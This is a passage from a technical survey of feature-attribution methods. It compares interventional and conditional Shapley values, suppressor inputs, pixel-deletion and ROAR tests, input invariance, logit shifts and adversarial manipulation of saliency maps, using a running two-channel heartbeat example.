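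The conditional values are closer to the signal map (1, 0), but the heartbeat channel still receives −0.5. Knowing the second channel alone doesn't change the expected output, but once the first channel is known, learning that the heartbeat was 3 rather than the expected 2 lowers the expected output from 2 to 1. For general $s$ and $d$, the conditional values are $(3s + d)/4$ and $(s - d)/4$, so each extra unit of heartbeat adds a quarter to the first channel's score and subtracts a quarter from the second's. Wilming and colleagues proved that the version of SHAP that accounts for correlated inputs behaves this way.

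Conditioning on the data can also give nonzero scores to inputs that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues consider $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the interventional values are (½, 0). The conditional values are (¼, ¼), because learning $x_2$ also reveals $x_1$, even though the function doesn't use $x_2$. They consider this clearly wrong and warn against changing SHAP, the popular software for Shapley values, to estimate conditional expectations more accurately. They also ran experiments, including one on smartphone motion data, in which the conditional values had larger errors. But those experiments took the interventional value itself, the weight times the input's distance from its mean, as the correct answer, so they show how much the two definitions differ but not which is better.

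Interventional values also have a drawback, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes as an out-of-distribution problem. Filling in missing inputs without regard to the known ones creates combinations that rarely or never occur. With $x_1$ held at 4, even an ordinary heartbeat of −1 would imply a signal of 5, five standard deviations above its mean. A linear model treats such inputs like any others, but a deep network's output may be close to arbitrary on inputs unlike its training data. The conditional form avoids this problem but requires an additional model of how all the inputs are related.

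### Credit risk and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the application. They call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and give one example for each.

In the credit case, an applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loan records to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced as many as ten of them, in that order, with the population average, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the interventional ranking.

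This result follows from the definitions. In a linear model, setting one feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so the interventional ranking is the best possible one for this test. The case still shows what the explanation is for, because the applicant is asking about the bank's formula, and a feature that does not appear in the formula cannot help.

In the biological case, researchers care about the disease and not about one model. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that forces many weights to zero. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes at every position in the list.

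The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Interventional values then give no credit to the dropped genes, some of which belong to the 40, while conditional values spread the credit over the group. Chen and colleagues found that interventional values worked about as well as conditional ones when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, whose penalty allows correlated genes to share weight. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation had taken six hours on a laptop.

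The gene experiment, however, did not include a distractor. The simulated response was computed from the measured genes, so no gene was useful only for correcting the measurement of another. Conditional values can be badly misleading when the target is a cause of the inputs. Martin and Haufe simulated patients in whom a high body mass index (BMI) goes with a higher risk of diabetes, and predicted diabetes from BMI, blood glucose and long-term average blood sugar. In the conditional Shapley values, a high BMI counted as evidence against diabetes. Both diabetes and BMI affect the two sugar readings, which are therefore colliders like the glucose reading in the breakfast example. A biologist using these values to look for risk factors would get the direction of the association wrong. The name "true to the data" therefore overstates what these scores show, because they depend on what each input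 adds to the others and can differ in sign from the input's own relation to the target.

Conditional values may help in another of Chen and colleagues' examples. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. BMI was not an input, and its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because BMI is correlated with inputs the model uses. If the omitted feature were race or sex, an auditor might want to know that the model can partly reconstruct it. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also reveal this.

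### What it means to use an input

Haufe and colleagues question what it means to say that a model "uses" an input or bases its decision on it, an idea on which the model-centred view rests. In one of their examples, $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $x_2$ is independent of the target $y$. The best model adds the two inputs and recovers $y$ exactly, so its output is statistically independent of $x_2$ even though $x_2$ is part of the sum.

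The heartbeat model has the same property. If only the second number in the computer's memory rises by 1, the output falls by 1. If the patient's heartbeat rises by 1, both channels rise, from (4, 3) to (5, 4), and the output stays at 1. The output therefore depends on the recorded number but not on the heartbeat. The dispute arises because "the second input" can refer to either.

Which one matters depends on what might change. If the heartbeat disappears from both channels, the input becomes (1, 0) and the model still gives the right answer, but if only the second electrode fails, the input becomes (4, 0) and the answer is wrong. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that a model that has learned to subtract unwanted variation, such as watermarks in photographs, does not necessarily perform worse on images without it.

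Martin and Haufe use the distinction to build a different kind of Shapley value. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the numbers inside the computer. Martin and Haufe instead set the other inputs by a hypothetical intervention in the world, which requires a causal diagram. In their breakfast example, fixing the glucose level by intervention breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast is no longer an alternative explanation and scores zero. The breakfast data still help in interpreting the glucose reading, but that benefit now counts towards the score for glucose.

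### Pixel-removal tests

A map meant to report what the network computes should be testable by experiment. Researchers usually test maps by removing pixels, as in pixel flipping, and call a map faithful if it passes. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the method from binary inputs to colour photographs because people had been judging maps by eye. They point out that a map outlining a whole handwritten 3 may look sensible without singling out the parts that distinguish a 3 from an 8. In their tests on three large photo collections, LRP did better than gradient maps and DeConvNet.

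Current versions usually measure two curves. For deletion, the tester removes pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the class score falls. For insertion, the tester starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures both curves on 1,000 images. It replaces deleted pixels with zero, starts insertion from a blurred copy, and subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

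As the proof for pixel flipping showed, maps score higher on these tests when they mark suppressors, and the gain is larger when the distractor is stronger. In the heartbeat example, setting the second channel to zero raises the average squared error from 0 to 1, and setting the first to zero raises it to 2. If the heartbeat had a variance of 100, the errors would be 100 and 101, so the two channels would score as almost equally important.

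Deletion tests that track the class score instead of the error give even stranger results. For a signal of 1 and a heartbeat of 3, deleting the second channel raises the output from 1 to 4, so the channel appears to count against the class. If the heartbeat is −3 instead, the input is (−2, −3) and the output is still 1. Deleting the second channel now lowers the output to −2, while deleting the first raises it to 3. The ranking that scores best on the test therefore puts the distractor first, although neither the signal nor the prediction has changed.

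Someone who wants a map to describe the function can accept all this, since removing the second channel does have these effects. But the tests have another problem, which matters for both views. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, object that an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images, not from the lost information.

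A remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain) trains new networks after every round of pixel removal. In this test, gradient maps, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs. Only four contained signal, but all 16 contained a much stronger distractor. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the wrong ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all twelve were gone.

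Whether the ranking was "completely wrong" depends on what one thinks a map should show. The original model probably used the twelve inputs to cancel the distractor, and it got worse without them, but a retrained model can cancel the distractor with the four inputs that remain. ROAR therefore measures whether the removed pixels held information that a new network cannot get from the remaining pixels, which depends more on the data than on the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network being tested is not the one that produced the map.

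Retraining does not always remove a suppressor's credit either. Without the second heartbeat channel, the best new model is half the first channel, with an average squared error of ½. Without the first channel, the error is 1. Retraining has halved both errors, so their ratio is unchanged. The second channel still gets credit because no other input can cancel the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues therefore include ROAR among the tests that share the limits of the methods they are supposed to judge.

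The result also depends on what replaces a removed pixel. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved this for linear models. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, so gradient times input is among the methods with the best possible deletion score. If uniform random noise is added to the pixel instead, the average change depends only on the weight, and the plain gradient scores best. Choosing a replacement value therefore means choosing a definition of importance. For a deep image classifier, they found that the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods changed with the replacement. Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data.

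Even a perfect score on insertion and deletion tests would not show that a map is faithful to what the network computes. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that these tests measure whether the chosen pixels control the output. A partly deleted image may produce the same output through a different internal computation from the one the network performed on the original.

### Which purposes each view serves

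Removal tests cannot settle the dispute, so the choice of map depends on what people want to use it for. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to find and delete unused inputs. For this purpose the map should show what the model computes, because a developer who relied on the signal map would delete the heartbeat channel and damage the model. An engineer who needs to know which sensor failures are dangerous also needs a map of what the model computes, as does the loan applicant who wants a different decision from the same formula.

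Finding shortcuts is harder. A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on something like a watermark that happened to appear mostly on photographs of one class. *Feature salience* points out that a watermark may also be a mere suppressor, and that attribution methods alone cannot distinguish the two cases. An investigator has to establish separately whether the input affects the output and whether it is related to the target:

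| | Related to the target | Unrelated to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it alone changes the output | Signal or shortcut | Suppressor |
| Changing it alone has no effect | Unused proxy | Irrelevant input |

A map of the model's computation distinguishes the rows, and a map with the statistical association property is meant to assign no importance to features in the right-hand column. Neither map distinguishes a signal from a shortcut, because both are related to the target in the training data and both affect the output. Telling them apart requires knowing why the relation exists and whether it will hold where the model will be used.

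For scientific discovery, an input's relation to the target matters more than its role in one model's formula. A map of such relations can still miss inputs that are informative only in combination, like the two coin tosses.

Choosing an intervention is the most demanding use of a map, because it requires knowing what causes the outcome. Haufe and colleagues mention an intensive care unit that uses a model to predict deaths, where doctors might look at a map to decide what to treat. Even a map without suppressors could mislead them, because changing a symptom may not help the patient, even if the symptom passes the test of statistical association. The doctors cannot learn from the model's formula what causes the deaths.

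*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that the question of which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This is reasonable when choosing what question a map should answer, since the mathematics doesn't determine whether a user should care more about the recorded number than the heartbeat, or treat a missing input as an average one. But a conclusion that someone draws from a map is either true or false. An engineer would be wrong to infer from (1, 0) that the second electrode can be unplugged, and a doctor would be wrong to infer from (4, −3) that the heartbeat contains information about the signal.

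## The view that a map must not change when the predictions do not

People who want the signal map (1, 0) disagree with those who want the computation map (4, −3) about the heartbeat channel, but both would be uneasy if the map changed while every prediction stayed the same. In their 2017 study of recoded inputs, Kindermans and colleagues proposed a requirement, input invariance, that rules this out. A map should respond to a change in the input only as the model does, so a recoding that does not affect the output should not affect the map. They reasoned that a map is unreliable if it depends on something that plays no part in the prediction.

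"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" (2017) proposed input invariance as a companion to the older requirement of implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires the same map for two networks that give equal outputs whenever they receive equal numbers. Input invariance extends this to networks that give equal outputs for the same photograph but receive it in different numerical codes. The main objection to the 2017 experiment is based on this difference.

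### A shift that cancels

The recoding adds a constant vector $m$ to every input and subtracts $w^\top m$ from the constant term of each first-layer neuron. If $f$ is the original network and $\tilde f$ the recoded one, then

$$\tilde f(z) = f(z - m), \qquad \nabla \tilde f(x + m) = \nabla f(x).$$

The second equation follows from the first by the chain rule.

In the heartbeat example, the model computes $x_1 - x_2$ and gives 1 for the input (4, 3). If $m = (-4, 0)$, then $w^\top m = -4$, the constant term rises from 0 to 4, and the recoded model computes $z_1 - z_2 + 4$. The input is now (0, 3), and the output is 0 − 3 + 4 = 1, as before. The gradient is still (1, −1), but gradient times input has changed from (4, −3) to (0, −3), so the only channel with information about the signal now scores zero. Its four units have moved into the constant term, which a map of the inputs does not show.

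### What happened to the maps of handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues tested the construction on MNIST digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then computed the second network from the first, without further training, using a shift of −1 so that it accepted pixels from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. In another test, they used a checkerboard image as the shift, which changes some pixels more than others.

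| Map | Uniform shift of −1 | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | Same |
| Guided Backpropagation | Same | Same |
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed |
| Basic LRP rule | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same | Changed |

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation depend only on the weights and on which neurons are active, so a constant shift in the input does not change them. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the shifted input, so the shift changes the scores. The basic LRP rule has the same problem because its root point is zero.

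Integrated gradients with a zero baseline failed for a related reason. An image of zeros is black in the original encoding but white after the shift of −1, so the method no longer compared the digit with the same picture.

The black baseline was an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset. This value fell from 0 to −1 along with the other pixel values, so each pixel's distance from the baseline stayed the same. The checkerboard shift varies from pixel to pixel, so a baseline with a single value can't match it. Suppose the checkerboard adds 0.5 to the pixels in every other square and nothing elsewhere. The smallest value is still 0, so the baseline doesn't change. A background pixel in a raised square is now 0.5 from the baseline instead of 0, and it receives a score wherever the average gradient is nonzero. The squares then show up in the map of the digit. PatternAttribution's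 maps stayed the same under both shifts because the method relies on covariances, which don't change when a constant is added to each pixel.

The freedom to choose $m$ also allows someone to choose the map. If $\hat s$ is the desired map and $g$ the gradient, then gradient times input will equal $\hat s$ for one particular image if

$$m_i = \frac{\hat s_i}{g_i} - x_i.$$

For example, $m = (-4, -8)$ gives the heartbeat input the scores (0, 5). The recoded input is (0, −5) and the constant term is −4, so the output is still 0 + 5 − 4 = 1. The heartbeat channel now seems to be the only evidence for the prediction.

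Kindermans and colleagues used this formula to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit. Without a limit on the shift, the map would have shown only the cat, so they restricted the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel to keep the digit visible. They had designed the shift for gradient times input, but the cat also appeared in the maps from the basic LRP rule and from integrated gradients with either baseline.

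Anyone who looked at the map would notice a cat in place of a digit. The paper expresses more concern about sound and text, where people cannot easily see that a map is wrong. It also concedes that many of the methods would have passed if someone had first normalised the data in a way that removed this particular shift.

### Moving the baseline with the data

The main objection is that the recoded network is a different function of the raw numbers. Given (0, 3), the original heartbeat model outputs −3 and the recoded one outputs 1, so implementation invariance does not require their maps to be equal. In a linear model, gradient times input measures each input's effect relative to zero. The recoded first channel is already at zero, so its score of zero is correct. The recoding changed the meaning of zero, which now stands for a reading of 4 on the old scale.

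If this is right, keeping the meaning of the reference fixed should restore the map, and it does. An old reading of (0, 0) becomes (−4, 0) in the new code. With that baseline, integrated gradients gives the first channel 1 × (0 + 4) = 4 and the second −1 × (3 − 0) = −3. The same holds for any network and any shift, because

$$(x_i + m_i - x'_i - m_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial z_i}\big(x' + m + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

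When the input and the baseline are shifted equally, the distance between them stays the same, and so do the gradients along the line that joins them. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline would therefore have removed the squares from the digit's map, and adding the cat's shift would have removed the cat.

Researchers had a name for this property before they applied it to neural networks. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list it as affine scale invariance: "the zero point and the units of a feature should not determine its attribution". Their example is a model that uses temperature, which should give the same scores in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write it as

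$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x), T(x'), F \circ T^{-1}\big),$$

where $A$ is the attribution method and $T$ replaces one input $x_i$ with $c\,x_i + d$. The input, the baseline and the function all change together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) contains a short proof for a family of methods that includes the one behind integrated gradients. A change of units multiplies the distance from the baseline by $c$ and divides the gradient by $c$, so the product stays the same. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved a converse. Among methods that follow a single path on which no input ever reverses direction, only integrated gradients has this property and also gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

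A change of units can also alter a gradient map without altering the predictions. Suppose the second electrode reports tenths of a unit, so that the input is (4, 30) and the weights are (1, −0.1). Gradient times input is still (4, −3), but the gradient map has changed from (1, −1) to (1, −0.1), and the second channel has almost vanished from it. Shifting the input has the opposite effect, changing gradient times input but not the gradient map. The 2017 experiment by Kindermans and colleagues tested only shifts, so it favoured gradient maps and could not reveal their sensitivity to units.

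Both kinds of recoding are routine. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, for example, normalised photographs with the mean and standard deviation of the training images. Zero then stands for an average value instead of black, so gradient times input gives an average pixel a score of zero, however the network uses it. *Feature salience* reports that inverting the code, so that dark pixels have the high values, lowered the scores of a bright watermark under some methods.

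The objection therefore holds for integrated gradients. In the MNIST experiment, the problem was an unnoticed change in the reference, not a fault in the formula. The objection is weaker for gradient times input and the basic LRP rule, which have no adjustable baseline. Replacing the input with its distance from a chosen reference would repair gradient times input, but the result would be a new method with a baseline. In practice, someone who downloads a finished network may not know which shift its developers applied, and so may be unable to move the baseline correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that many gradient implementations use a baseline of zeros, and recommends that researchers report such assumptions with the map.

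### Choosing the baseline

Moving the baseline with the data keeps a map stable, but someone still has to choose the baseline in the first place. In the heartbeat example, different choices give very different maps:

| Baseline | What it represents | Scores for (4, 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | No signal and no heartbeat | (4, −3) | 1 |
| (3, 3) | The same heartbeat without the signal | (1, 0) | 1 |
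| (4, 0) | A failed second electrode | (0, −3) | −3 |

All three sets of scores satisfy completeness. The last sum is −3 because the model outputs 4 for (4, 0). The baseline (3, 3) produces the signal map, but choosing it requires knowing the heartbeat in this particular recording, which the a-rule has to estimate from data. An engineer who worries about the second electrode has a better reason to choose (4, 0), because the model would receive this reading if the electrode failed. If a program shifts the readings before they reach the model, the baseline needs the same shift.

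For photographs there is seldom such a clear reason. A black image represents missing content poorly if the object is itself black, because the object's black pixels match the baseline and so score zero. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that different baselines can yield qualitatively different explanations, and describes earlier work in which each baseline expresses a different idea of what a missing feature is.

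*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score that combines insertion and deletion tests. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The choice of baseline matters, since changing it alone nearly doubled the score. But this is weak evidence that blurring is the right choice, because the score also depends on what replaces the missing pixels in the tests.

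Expected Gradients, which *FRInGe* describes, avoids relying on a single reference by drawing baselines from a reference distribution, usually the data, and averaging the resulting maps. These baselines move with any recoding because the recoded images already contain the shift, so even a checkerboard shift would cancel. For a linear model, the average score equals the interventional Shapley value, so the heartbeat input again gets (4, −3). An averaged map can therefore satisfy input invariance and still mark the suppressor.

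### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier's logits can also change without changing its predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can give the gradient of a single logit any shape. The input and its encoding stay the same here, so moving a baseline does not solve the problem.

The heartbeat model becomes a classifier with two classes, A and B, if its output serves as the logit of A and the logit of B is always 0. For the input (4, 3), the logits are 1 and 0, and the probability of A is 0.73. Adding $x_2$ to both logits, or subtracting $x_1$ from both, gives the following results:

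| Added function $g$ | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A | Gradient of A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ | 0 | 0.73 | (1, −1) |
| $x_2$ | $x_1 = 4$ | $x_2 = 3$ | 0.73 | (1, 0) |
| $-x_1$ | $-x_2 = -3$ | $-x_1 = -4$ | 0.73 | (0, −1) |

The three classifiers give equal probabilities for every possible input, but the gradient map of A marks both channels in the first classifier, only the informative channel in the second and only the heartbeat in the third. A deletion test that tracks the logit is no more dependable, because setting the second channel to zero raises A's logit from 1 to 4 in the first classifier but leaves it at 4 in the second. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that such tests measure changes in the probabilities or in accuracy.

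In the Grad-CAM example from *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, the network was VGG19, a large image classifier, and the added function was ten times the sum of all activations at the upper left position of the last pooling layer. This function moved the map computed from the logits for "football" from the ball to the upper left corner. The map for "maze" also highlighted that corner, whereas the original network's map for "maze" had highlighted lines drawn on the grass.

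Further training would not remove the change. The training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added function is zero. If trained from scratch with the same starting weights, the altered network would end up with the same weights as the original. According to the paper, anyone with access to a public collection of models could make such a change, and users would hardly notice it.

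It is less clear whether anything similar happens without tampering. Ordinary training does not determine $g$, so two training runs could in principle produce equal probabilities and different logit gradients. But the maps of ordinary networks usually look orderly, and Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why. A logit can also measure how typical an image is of its class. Adding $g$ changes how typical every image appears but not which class fits it best. They suggested that gradient maps look sensible when the logits happen to capture what images of a class look like, which is separate from how the network tells the classes apart.

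To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a penalty that made its logits a better model of the images, and another had a penalty that made them a worse one. Accuracy fell from 78.0% in the standard network to 72.2% with the first penalty and 74.9% with the second. The researchers then used each version's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels, and measured the standard network's accuracy. Gradients from the version with the better image model identified the pixels that mattered least to the standard network more accurately than that network's own gradients did.

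This would be surprising if a logit gradient only reflected one network's decisions. However, a third version, with only a penalty on the size of its gradients, also did better than the standard network, so the benefit may come from smoother gradients and not from a better model of the images. The researchers advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. If logit gradients are unavoidable, they recommend networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties.

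### Probabilities and losses

The obvious repair is to compute the map from the probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, proved that this removes the effect of $g$. The reason is easiest to see when the gradient of the probability is in the form

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(\nabla f_c - \nabla f_k).$$

Every term contains a difference between two logit gradients, and $\nabla g$ cancels in each. For all three classifiers in the table, the result is 0.73 × 0.27 × (1, −1), or about (0.20, −0.20).

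The formula also shows that the map from a probability marks what favours class $c$ over the other classes, whereas a logit gradient marks anything that raises the score of $c$, including things that raise every other score equally. Cai proved that Grad-CAM maps obey the same formula before the method discards negative values. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for the cat also highlighted the dog. The probability map for the cat did not, because it subtracts the dog's map.

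The repair can fail when the network is very confident, because the factor $p_c\,p_k$ is then tiny. If the signal in the heartbeat example rises from 1 to 10, the gradient of the probability shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.00005 per channel. Brightening the map would make up for this in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it also amplifies rounding errors. In Cai's example, a network recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the map from the logit highlighted the animal but the map from the probability did not.

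The training loss has the same problem. The loss for the correct class is $-\log p_c$, so its gradient is $-\nabla p_c / p_c$, which is the same map with the sign reversed and a different overall brightness. Adding $g$ to every logit does not change this map either, and it also fades as the probability approaches 1. Srinivas and Fleuret add that random effects of training can easily dominate such small gradients. Cai instead adds the logit to the logarithm of the probability, which keeps the map from fading. But this sum includes the logit itself, so adding $g$ to every logit changes the map again.

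Advice on which output to use is contradictory. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, because training compares them with the correct labels. They make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite in its tests, where Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. These findings are compatible if ordinary networks contain no harmful $g$, because protecting against it would then not improve benchmark results. An auditor who cannot trust a network's supplier has a stronger reason to use probabilities.

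Even computing a map from probabilities protects it only against changes that leave the predictions exactly equal. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a fine ripple, $\epsilon \sin(kx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by up to 10. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned large image classifiers so that their maps changed radically while accuracy fell by about 2%. Input invariance and implementation invariance do not rule out either result, because the outputs in both cases are only nearly the same.

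## When a tiny perturbation changes the map, is the method or the network at fault?

A max-pooling unit with two inputs computes $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. For the input (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because a very small change in the second input does not affect the output. For (0.99, 1.00), the output is also 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Each input moved by only 0.01 and the function stayed the same, yet the map flipped. Moving a baseline or computing the map from probabilities would not help here, because the input was not recoded and the logits were not altered.

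### Random and chosen changes to photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for such jumps in 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional classifier, had classified correctly. They required only the label to stay the same, but the network's confidence also hardly changed. They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. They compared the maps before and after by counting how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000 and by computing the rank correlation over all pixels.

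As a control, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 of the 256 intensity levels. On average, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. For comparison, two unrelated maps would share only about 2%, because a photograph of this size has about 50,000 pixels. The overlap count also does not distinguish a high score that shifts to a neighbouring pixel from one that moves across the picture. According to an appendix, the random changes altered local pockets of the maps but did not substantially alter their global shape. A viewer checking whether the network relied on the dog or the grass would probably have reached the same conclusion from the maps made before and after the change.

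Perturbations of the same size changed the map far more when the researchers designed them to do so. Some were meant to lower the scores of the top pixels, some to shift the map's centre of mass, and some to concentrate the scores in a chosen region. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Of the three methods, integrated gradients produced the maps that were hardest to change.

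Dombrowski and colleagues set a stricter condition, keeping the network's whole output nearly constant while they perturbed 100 photographs to steer the maps towards arbitrary targets. They did this on VGG-16 for each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. All six produced maps that closely resembled their targets, one of which was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". No label changed, and the results were comparable on three other networks and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. PatternAttribution had passed the earlier tests with suppressors and recoded inputs, but its maps could still be manipulated by a chosen perturbation.

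### Why the gradient can turn while the output stays the same

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $S$ is the class score and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as each input changes. In a linear model, such as the heartbeat model, $H$ is zero, so the gradient map cannot move.

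Ghorbani and colleagues then consider the simplest nonlinear case, a single unit $S = g(w^\top x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and a perturbation changes every score by the same relative amount:

$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta$$

The size of this effect depends on $w^\top\delta$. Suppose the weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over $d$ inputs, and each input moves by $\epsilon$. If every move has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about $\epsilon$, however many inputs there are.

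A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so for such a unit a chosen perturbation is about 390 times as effective as random noise of the same size. The factor is 28 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels. This fits the finding that the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb than the ImageNet photographs. It also helps explain why the gradient maps were fairly stable in the 2016 MNIST experiment, which used only random noise.

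The single unit is too simple to show a change in the map's pattern, because its gradient always points along $w$. A perturbation can brighten or dim the whole map, but only by changing the output. Changing the pattern while the output stays constant takes at least two units with different weights, like the two branches of a maximum, and deep networks have many. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the prediction fastest. They describe the two directions as orthogonal, which means that an image can move along one without moving along the other.

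Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem about gradient maps. Consider all the images that give exactly the same output as the original. They form a surface $S$ in the space of images, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, so the map can change only as fast as the surface bends. A circle shows the principle in two dimensions. A step of length $s$ along a circle of radius $r$ turns the perpendicular by $s/r$ radians, so the same step has a much greater effect on a tight circle than on a wide one. The theorem states that

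$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images on the surface, and $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, so only its direction matters. The curvature $\lambda_{\max}$ measures the surface's sharpest bend in the neighbourhood; for a circle of radius $r$, it would be $1/r$. The distance $d_g$ is the shortest path between the images that stays on the surface. It can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images may be far apart by this measure.

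The second half of the inequality relates the curvature to the network's construction. A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, where curvature has no finite value, so the theorem applies to networks with a rounded version called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the corner sharper, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem also assumes that the surface near $p$ is in one piece and that the gradient near $p$ never becomes too short, which would make its direction unstable.

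The maximum at the start of this section can be written as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, so its corner can be rounded too. For the input (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is (1.00, 0.00) with $\beta = 1000$, (0.73, 0.27) with $\beta = 100$ and (0.50, 0.50) with $\beta = 1$. Swapping the inputs swaps these numbers, which completely reverses the gradient at $\beta = 1000$ but hardly changes it at $\beta = 1$. Dombrowski and colleagues use the same rounding to compute steadier maps.

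The theorem puts an upper limit on how much a gradient map can change, so low curvature guarantees a stable map, but high curvature only makes an unstable one possible. For a ReLU network, $\beta$ is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. The proof covers only gradient maps, although the experiments with LRP and PatternAttribution suggest that something similar holds for those methods.

### The case against the network and the case against the method

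Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change in the map to the network's fragility rather than to a flaw in the gradient method. They argue that the gradient correctly measures sensitivity to infinitesimal changes at both the original and the perturbed image, so if the two maps differ, the network's sensitivity differs too. They still see a danger for users, since a doctor might use a map to choose where to take a biopsy.

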